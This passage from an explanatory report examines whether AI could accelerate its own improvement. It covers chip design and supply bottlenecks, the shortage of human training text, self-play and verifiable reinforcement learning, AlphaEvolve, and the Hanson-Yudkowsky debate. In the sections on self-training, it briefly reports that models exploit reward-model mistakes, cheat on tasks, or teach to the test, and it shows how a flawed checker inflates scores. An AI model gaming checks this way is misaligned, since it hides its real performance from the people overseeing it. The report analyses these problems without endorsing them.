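Even 5% could be enough, because when software is close to sustaining its own acceleration, a small contribution from elsewhere can make growth explosive. In the two-sector example, where the effect of software on itself is 0.9, its effect on chip research has to exceed 0.075 for growth to be explosive. If the effect of software on itself were 0.98, the effect on chip research would only have to exceed 0.015.

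The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which Anthropic had not reached in August 2026, so the six years are not a forecast from today. The simulation also relies on trends from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Ord's objection to smooth growth equations applies especially to hardware, because a chip factory takes years to build.

The NBER model allows for bottlenecks, where progress depends on tasks that AI can't yet do. Its result still holds if AI takes over more tasks fast enough. For chips, that depends on how quickly AI learns the engineering and physical work beyond software.

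### What AI can do for chips so far

AI has made the most visible progress in chip design. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor.io reported in a paper that Design Conductor, its system of AI agents, had designed a complete processor core in 12 hours from a 219-word description. A commercial chip takes 18 to 36 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. The agents produced a finished layout, the file a factory uses to print the chip.

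But the comparison overstates what the agents achieved, because commercial chips are usually much more complicated. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the processor performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Verkor.io had tested the design only in simulation, using manufacturing rules written for research rather than for a real factory, and nobody had made the chip.

The design also took a lot of computing, "many tens of billions of tokens" according to Tom's Hardware. Chan and colleagues used a figure of half a million tokens per working day for an AI researcher. At that rate, even 20 billion tokens would be 40,000 days of work. This comparison is loose because the total may include text that the agents read as well as text they wrote. Still, the agents apparently replaced months of waiting with a lot of trial and error, which is worthwhile when computers can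 check each attempt but not when each attempt requires a batch of real chips.

Companies that make chip-design tools now sell agents for checking designs. At the Computex trade show in 2026, Cadence announced what it called the first fully autonomous AI design engineer. According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026), thousands of Nvidia engineers already use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, and each will use Cadence's agents to run hundreds of simulations. This is a supplier's description of a planned use, and engineers would still direct the agents. Checking is a sensible place to start because a simulation can quickly show whether a circuit does what its designers intended.

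Faster design can shorten only part of the chip-technology loop. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture in large numbers. Even if AI could design it instantly, the loop would still take a year.

To shorten the rest, AI would need semiconductor physics to understand how ever smaller transistors behave, and materials science to find substances to make them from. It would also need the process engineering knowledge to adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps until most of the chips on each wafer work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields lag behind. Even when a computer suggests a promising material, engineers still have to test in a factory whether it survives every later step of production.

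Chip production needs an even wider range of skills. Robots would have to handle unfamiliar objects, repair machines and work on building sites, and AI would have to coordinate thousands of suppliers and each plant's electricity supply. Software can already help plan deliveries, which is largely office work, but installing a printing machine is physical work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count robotics among the main reasons this loop would start last. An AI that designed excellent processors would therefore still depend on human technicians for some time.

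### What holds supply back now

Data centres in the United States have run into strong local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a June 2026 report in *The Economist* that developers cancelled at least 20 projects because of it in the first three months of the year. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion, or about two years of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The loss to AI companies may be smaller, since they can build some of this capacity elsewhere. But AI can't remove this obstacle just by getting better at engineering, and voters may object more strongly as AI becomes more powerful.

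Governments could also slow the economic loop by restricting what companies sell. Cunningham and colleagues point to the Trump administration, which responded to Claude Mythos despite its earlier hands-off approach. They argue that even minor obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue, leaving less money for more computing power.

Electricity and capital could also limit growth in computing. Each part of the supply chain has to keep up with the others. A shortage of memory chips or of grid connections for data centres could hold back growth even if factories made plenty of processors, because the processors couldn't be used without them.

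A chip shortage may limit the largest training runs first. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the 3.3-fold growth in total AI computing capacity. If both trends continued, the largest runs would take up a growing share of the world's AI chips. Eventually they could grow no faster than the total supply, and developers would have fewer chips left for experiments, AI researchers and the customers whose payments keep the economic loop going.

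## What an AI can learn from once human text runs out

More chips help a developer only if it has data to train on. The largest language models already learn from tens of trillions of words, and the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than computing power. An AI would need another source of data to become superintelligent in any case, because nobody has written down how to do things that no person can do.

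### How much human text is left

The usual estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They reached it in three steps:

1. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, which would contain roughly 510 trillion tokens of text.
2. Once duplicates are gone, only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on.
3. Developers can train on the good text more than once, which makes it worth up to five times as much.

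This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, used 15 trillion. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The full forecast's median date for reaching the limit is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a small model on extra data to make it cheaper to run, and a moderate amount of this would bring the date forward to 2027.

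Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still repeats the forecast range of 2026 to 2032. Chan and colleagues cite the forecast when they warn that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Text could also run out sooner. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would take them from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion during 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened, because several leading developers no longer publish the size of their training sets.

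These dates are all uncertain. In 2022 the same team predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later because carefully filtered web pages were better training material than expected, and because repeating text in training did less harm than expected. But new sources of text don't delay the shortage for long when demand more than doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and private messages hold about as much text as their upper estimate for the whole indexed web, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. It would also seriously breach people's privacy.

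### Making the same text go further

The cheapest response is to train on the same text again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps by comparing repeated text with fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

Here U is the number of unique tokens the model sees, D is the number it trains on, counting repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would produce an equally good model. If two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as 1.9 billion fresh ones, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

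A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text, and later passes were worth less. The average repeated token was worth half a new one after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it trained on 300. Too much repetition did harm, and about a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

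Larger models also did best with fewer passes over the same text. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A fixed amount of text therefore limits how large a model is worth training, and extra compute beyond that point makes the result worse. The exact numbers may not hold for leading models, which are far larger, or for other training methods, which might work better with repeated text.

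Another option is to add machine-written reasoning to existing text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares two models of 8 billion parameters, each trained for 40 billion tokens but limited to 10 billion tokens of original documents. One model read the documents four times, while the other read them once with reasoning added to each. They did about equally well at first, but then the first model levelled off or improved only slowly while the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the model that wrote the reasoning had already learned from much other text.

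### Why imitation might stall near human level

Even an unlimited supply of human text might not be enough. A language model trained to predict the next word gets the best average score by giving each word the probability that people would write it. If people get a certain kind of problem wrong 70% of the time, a perfect imitator will too. Expert demonstrations have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are.

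An imitator can still outdo the people it learned from. It can combine a tax lawyer's knowledge with an organic chemist's, and it can average out individual people's mistakes. If three people are each right two-thirds of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 74% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed something similar in chess in 2024. They trained a model only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, and it played at about 1500 when it stuck to the moves to which it assigned the highest probability. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone makes.

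Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name in the last chapter has to work it out from those clues.

An experiment reproduced this effect. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model received part of the table, followed by the sequence, and had to predict each symbol. It learned to use the visible part of the table and to infer the rest from the sequence so far, even though the program that generated the data did no inferring.

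So imitation doesn't strictly limit a model to human level, but it directly rewards the model only for predicting people, not for being better than them.

### AlphaZero and the certain win

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, used none. It started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi and improved by playing itself:

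1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a guess at who will win. Its weights are random at first, so these outputs are worthless.
2. Before each move, a search program explores several hundred continuations, concentrating on the moves that the network rates highly. It usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. AlphaZero plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine who won.
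4. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its guess about the winner comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next search, which then finds better moves still.

AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the moves chosen by its search, which plays slightly better than the network alone, and the final results of the games correct both. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

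Human games would probably have held it back. DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned only Go, on games by human experts. That version was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught version became the stronger player within a day.

Chess is unusually well suited to self-play. Its rules provide a perfect simulator, every game has a clear result, a computer can play a game in almost no time, and the opponent is always at the right level because the system plays against itself. Few kinds of intellectual work have all these advantages.

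### Practising mathematics and code

Verifiable tasks come closest. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far reinforcement learning on them can go with R1-Zero, an experimental model that Guo and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. The method is fairly simple:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example 16, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one 0.
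3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It then makes the attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts get +1.73 and the incorrect ones get −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or none are, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing.

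Without being shown how to reason, R1-Zero began writing longer solutions, rechecking its steps and trying other approaches, because solutions like that were correct more often. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero started from a model that had already trained on trillions of tokens, most of them human text. That starting point was necessary because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem would produce a success to learn from in only about one of every 60,000 groups of 16 attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that some models trained in this way solved fewer problems than the original models when both had hundreds of attempts at each one, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia reported the same year that much longer training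 did produce solutions that the original model never found, so the earlier training may have been too short.

### Systems that set their own problems

People still had to supply the problems for R1-Zero. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single model sets the problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer checks the answer by running the code.

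The difficult part is getting the model to set useful problems. If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the model receives a reward of 1 − *s* for setting it, or nothing if no attempt succeeds. A problem that one attempt in four solves earns 0.75, while one that every attempt solves earns 0. The model therefore tends to set problems that it can only just solve, which serve the same purpose as AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent.

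A model with 7 billion parameters, which had also learned from human text first, practised only on code but improved at mathematics as well. On average it did better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

Without a computer to check the answers, this works less well. R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), has one copy of a model write maths questions and another answer each one several times, then treats the most common answer as correct. After three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct had fallen from 79% to 63%. This was partly because the questions had got harder, but the system was still training on more errors.

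### Checking has to be easier than producing

A model can teach itself only if it, or some tool it uses, can recognise a good answer more reliably than the model can produce one. For example, a sudoku takes a while to solve but seconds to check. Similarly, when a programmer reports a bug, a model can write a test for it and use the test to filter its own attempted fixes. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* observes that writing the test is usually easier than writing the fix. But if a model doesn't know when an obscure bridge opened, rereading its answer won't show it whether the date is right.

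Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap in 2024 by having language models check their own answers. One version of the gap grew steadily with the compute used to train the model, which is encouraging for self-training. But the gains from repeated rounds of self-improvement soon levelled off.

A made-up example shows why an imperfect checker eventually becomes a problem. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 65% are obviously wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing. The checker accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and all of the convincing wrong ones. In each round, the model trains on the accepted answers until its own answers have the same mix of the three types.

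| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 39% |
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 81% | 92% |
| 5 | 78% | 92% |
| 10 | 68% | 93% |
| 20 | 42% | 96% |

The first two rounds improve the model a lot. After that it gets worse, because the checker rates convincing errors slightly higher than correct answers. The checker's ratings keep rising, so anyone who relied on them would think the model was still improving.

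DeepSeek scored R1-Zero with fixed rules instead of another neural network because a model in long training tends to find and exploit a network's mistakes. Fixed rules are imperfect too, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks. A formal proof checker leaves much less room for error, as long as the formal statement matches what people wanted to prove.

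In AI research, this gap is wide for speeding up code and narrow for choosing research directions, so self-training is likely to improve a model's coding sooner than its judgement.

### Training on its own output

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about synthetic data in 2023, when they described model collapse. If each new model trains only on text from the previous model, the text it produces becomes more uniform and less realistic with every generation.

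When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears once in every million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor never learns it, and neither do any later models.

Replacing the human text is what does the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out in 2024 what happens in a simple statistical model. When each generation trains only on the last one's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the hundredth has 100 times the error of the first. When each trains on the original data plus everything produced since, the first generation's error gets multiplied by

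1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the original data stayed in the training set.

Developers can avoid collapse by keeping their existing collections of human text, but adding to those collections gets harder. Stanford HAI cites an analysis in which the company Graphite found that AI had generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

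Even when synthetic data doesn't cause collapse, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real data in the first stage of training. Mixing the two sometimes makes training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. The evidence is more favourable for later stages such as reinforcement learning, and synthetic data has also produced good results with smaller models. About 40% of the training data for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was synthetic. GPT-4o helped to produce that data, yet Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests.

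### Whether a closed system can learn anything new

A more basic objection is that a system that trains on its own output can't gain information at all. Information theory seems to support this. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. For any fixed procedure f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Processing some data can therefore add no more information than the procedure itself contains. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method are both short, so by this measure AlphaZero's network contains almost no information, although it fills megabytes and plays better than anyone alive.

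Finzi and colleagues reply that the inequality doesn't account for the computation required. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can see that move just by knowing the rules. For a person or machine with limited computing power, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of calculation.

They propose a measure called epiplexity that takes this into account. It is roughly the amount of structure a learner can extract from data with a given amount of computing power, leaving out whatever still looks random to it. They tested the idea on a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row.

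- With rule 15 the pattern was simple, and the model soon learned everything there was to learn.
- With rule 30 the result looked random, and the model made no progress.
- With rule 54 the model kept improving as training continued, because there was a lot of structure to find.

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing to apply, so what the model could learn depended on the kind of computation. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a transformation used to make synthetic data should not be easy to undo. Changing a document's font adds nothing, but working out the consequences of a set of axioms can add a lot.

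This seems to answer the objection for mathematics, games and much of programming, where the starting rules already imply the answers. It doesn't help with facts those rules don't imply, such as the side effects of a new drug. Epiplexity also doesn't measure usefulness, since a model can extract plenty of structure irrelevant to the task.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think the way forward is for AI to learn from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI will soon learn mostly this way. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

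They want to extend this to agents that act in the world for months or years and are rewarded for measured results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate. They object to human judges because a judge who can't see the merit of a new strategy will mark it down, which again limits the system to human level.

Villalobos and colleagues likewise expect that AI will need to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. But AlphaProof could learn from 100 million proofs only because checking a proof takes so little computation. Exam results take months to arrive and depend on much besides the tutor. An agent might also raise exam marks by teaching to the test, which would be another convincing error, but harder to spot.

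### How much data learning really needs

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Researchers who run a competition for data-efficient language models estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. A model trained on 10 trillion words has read 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model also learns to write in dozens of languages and pass medical exams, but the child needs far fewer words to learn to hold a sensible conversation.

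Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, argues that children also learn from what they see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received around 10^14 bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text alone won't lead to human-level intelligence and that machines should learn to predict how the physical world behaves, for example from video.

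The calculation shows less than he claims. Much of that visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without it. Evolution may have given the brain a head start, or the brain may learn more efficiently than current AI does. If it learns more efficiently, a better learning method exists, and human or AI researchers might find it. With that method, the 300 trillion tokens would be far more than enough.

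LeCun also argues that errors compound. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. The argument assumes that models can't recover from mistakes, but R1-Zero learned to go back and correct its own. Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't have a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks if every mistake were final.

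How much the shortage matters also depends on where past progress came from. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, which developers made mainly by filtering, choosing and generating better training material. Cunningham and colleagues list him among the writers who think data could become a bottleneck. They contrast this view with work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

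Olmo 3, a model described by Stanford HAI, fits Millidge's view. Its developers concentrated on removing duplicates and selecting good data, and the 32-billion-parameter version came fairly close to much larger models on several tests. It still trailed them, scoring 78% on a mathematics competition where Grok 4, with an estimated 3 trillion parameters, scored 93%. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't show whether Millidge is right, because they didn't cover data quality.

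If Millidge is right, millions of artificial researchers would spend much of their time producing training data instead of inventing new network designs. They could produce it quickly for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but much more slowly for everything else.

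## The fields of knowledge that AI research draws on

To improve AI, a system would need to know a lot of mathematics and computer engineering, and how neural networks behave in training. It would also have to measure whether a model had improved, create training data, and choose which experiments to use computing power on. It would need very little law or medicine. Most of this knowledge is in published papers and code, and computers can test much of it.

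The table divides the knowledge into eight fields. Chan and colleagues take a similarly broad view of advances in AI software, including better data, training environments and research management as well as better algorithms. Several examples come from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent that improves programs by trial and error. The last column gives rough judgements, because no common test covers all eight fields.

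| Field | What it contributes | A documented improvement | Can a computer test it? | AI's ability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning theory and training practice | Network designs, training methods and settings | A better balance of model size and data, worth a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency by 2023 | Yes, but large tests are expensive and small ones can mislead | Good at tuning, unproven at major new designs |
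| Mathematics and statistics | Faster calculations, and ways to tell a real gain from luck | Multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Yes, usually cheaply | Very strong |
| Software and distributed systems | Code that keeps thousands of chips busy | A faster calculation that cut the training time of Google's Gemini by 1% | Yes, usually quickly | Very strong, with gaps in hard debugging |
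| Computer architecture | Chips suited to training and running models | A new type of memory that gave Google's AI chip 30 times the bandwidth | The design, but not the finished chip | Good at small changes to circuits |
| Measurement of capability | Evidence of whether a change helped | Time horizons, which still separate models that get top marks on older tests | Partly, because a test may not reflect useful work | Good at running tests, less reliable at interpreting them |
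| Data and training environments | Examples and problems to learn from | Absolute Zero, which learned from coding problems it set itself | Yes for code and mathematics, often not elsewhere | Strong where a computer can check the answers |
| Brains and cognition | Ideas about how to learn | Convolutional networks, based on the visual cortex | The borrowed idea, but not the claim about the brain | Little evidence |
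| Running a research programme | Choices about which questions to pursue and with what resources | A search that needs thousands of proposals where its predecessor needed millions | Only slowly | Weakest |

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions a program can score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and supplies an evaluation function, which is code that scores any version.
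2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits. The 2025 system used a fast model to try many ideas and a more capable one for occasional better suggestions.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail early.
5. Promising versions go into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't settle on one too soon.

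*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. Most of the edits can be useless as long as the evaluation function identifies the few good ones. If one edit in 1,000 improved the program, 5,000 edits would yield about five improvements to build on.

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, could change only 10 to 20 lines of code and gained nothing from larger language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and does better as the underlying model improves. The second difference matters for the improvement loop, because a better model would not have made FunSearch better at improving models.

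### What AlphaEvolve gained

The scheduling gain was in Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that a machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power sits idle, a problem known as stranded resources. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs that wastes less. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

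AlphaEvolve also improved kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Training involves multiplying very large matrices (tables of numbers), which the chip has to split into pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which made one kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so no speed-up to it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32.5% speed-up in a kernel for attention, a central calculation in transformers.

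In hardware, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. Engineers checked that the circuit still worked and added it to a forthcoming version of the chip. By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system had also found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months.

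These gains feed back into the improvement loop, but they are small. A 1% cut saves less than a day of a three-month training run. If Google's computing capacity grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, it expands by 0.7% about every two days. The savings are still worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but saving experts' time may matter more. Optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of skilled work.

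Outsiders can't check the gains inside Google. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found them impressive but said he had too little information to evaluate them. The evidence for the search method itself is better, because *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

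AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result has limited practical value. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the standard way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. A program can divide larger matrices into blocks and apply the method repeatedly, so the saving over Strassen's method grows to about 10% for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. But AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three multiplications of real numbers. Davis calculated that for matrices of real numbers, the new method would need between 50 and 144 multiplications, which is worse than Strassen's. Gemini's faster training came from the better way of splitting matrices, not from this result.

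### What people had to supply

AlphaEvolve finds ways to reach a goal, but people have to define the goal precisely enough for a program to score it. An engineer who scored scheduling rules only by how many jobs they finished might get a rule that never ran the largest jobs.

Google DeepMind says that most of its mathematics experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both accounts could be accurate, since people often notice a missing requirement only when they see a solution that ignores it. Davis had already asked Google to publish how much human time each result took and which problems AlphaEvolve had failed to improve on.

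The system also can't handle tasks that need manual experiments. This excludes most laboratory science but little AI research, because AI experiments are programs.

### Small changes and large ones

In computer architecture, AI has mostly improved parts of existing designs. *EvolVE* (2026) describes an AI search over the code that specifies a circuit. The search reduced the delay in one circuit by 12% but changed an image-processing circuit by less than 1%, apparently because the human design left little to improve. When the researchers asked for a faster version of another circuit, the new version took up about a fifth more chip area. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else has to fit on the chip.

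Larger design decisions have brought much larger gains. Slow memory held back Google's first TPU, so engineers gave the next version a different type of memory with 30 times the bandwidth, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Between that version and the recent Ironwood, they also made a 36-fold increase in the number of chips that work together as one machine. Choices like these require knowledge of future AI models, memory prices and what factories can produce, as well as circuit design.

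The evidence on training methods is similar. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. This claim comes from AlphaEvolve's supplier, and Klarna may have had more room for improvement than a leading AI developer. There is no public record of an AI system inventing anything as important as the transformer.

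### Measurement, brains and research judgement

Every other field relies on measurement, because a developer that can't tell whether a change helped may keep a bad one. Suppose one model answers 70% of 500 test questions correctly and another 72%. If each model faced a different random set of questions, the difference between their scores would typically vary by about 3 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. Developers also have to judge what to test. METR's time horizons addressed the problem of models reaching top marks on older benchmarks, but they still depend on having long enough tasks.

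Brain research has mostly given AI ideas for network designs. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each respond to edges in one small part of the visual field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a neural network on similar principles, which led to convolutional networks that detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. An artificial neuron connected to a whole 200×200 image needs 40,000 weights, while one connected to a 5×5 patch needs only 25.

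A system could probably improve AI without learning much more about the brain, as human researchers have done. But children learn language from far fewer words than models do, so understanding how children do it could be a valuable shortcut. Ideas borrowed from the brain are easy to test in a neural network, but finding out how the brain works requires experiments on people and animals. Google DeepMind mentions that AlphaEvolve has helped discover neuroscience models that people can interpret, but gives no details.

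Many researchers expect that AI good enough at coding will soon be able to do the rest of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI progressing from programming help to independent research, and one said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may favour those who take the idea seriously.

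The prediction has held up well for engineering but not yet for running a research programme, as Kirgis and colleagues found with their two NeurIPS projects. Research judgement is harder to practise because a choice of research direction can take months to show results, while a program may show its result in seconds. AlphaEvolve does one small part of running a programme, choosing which ideas to develop further. It needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions, but it is unclear how much of that comes from better choices and how much from better language models.

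### A few insights or thousands of details

In a 2008 online debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much an AI would need to know.

Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to be enough. He used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier, as calculus did in physics. He thought the most powerful insights would concern the algorithms of thought. For example, an AI that designed a better way to store and retrieve memories could adopt it and perform later tasks better, including further improvements to itself.

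His main evidence was evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. Yet people build things far beyond anything chimpanzees can make, so fairly small changes in brain design seem to have had enormous effects. One weakness of this argument is that people, unlike chimpanzees, also inherit thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

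Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a mass of detail. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools never made the team radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, arguing that no grand theory would let someone design a vastly better New York because the city works through many details that depend on one another.

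Yudkowsky's answer was that Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat spent forty years trying to capture knowledge as logical statements. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He wanted people to enter knowledge by hand until the systems knew enough to learn by reading. Hanson found this plausible, but Yudkowsky called the hand-entered facts "fake knowledge". He said that a program full of facts but without the underlying algorithms is like a tape recorder playing back human words.

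### What language models have shown

Language models are strong evidence against Lenat's method, because they learned from ordinary text through a general training method, without anyone entering facts one by one. Stephen Wolfram, who develops mathematical software, never managed to use Cyc, although he called it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, argues that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work, because every skill would need its own engineering.

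But language models also support Hanson's broader claim that ability depends on content. The same training method produces nothing useful until the network has learned from an enormous amount of text written by millions of people. Many small improvements have also mattered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

The evidence on big insights is more favourable to Yudkowsky, since the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But the gains from both became this large only as training runs grew. In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had come closest to predicting it. He still didn't think this was enough to expect that a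 vastly larger version of the same design would reach human-level ability.

### Chollet's objection

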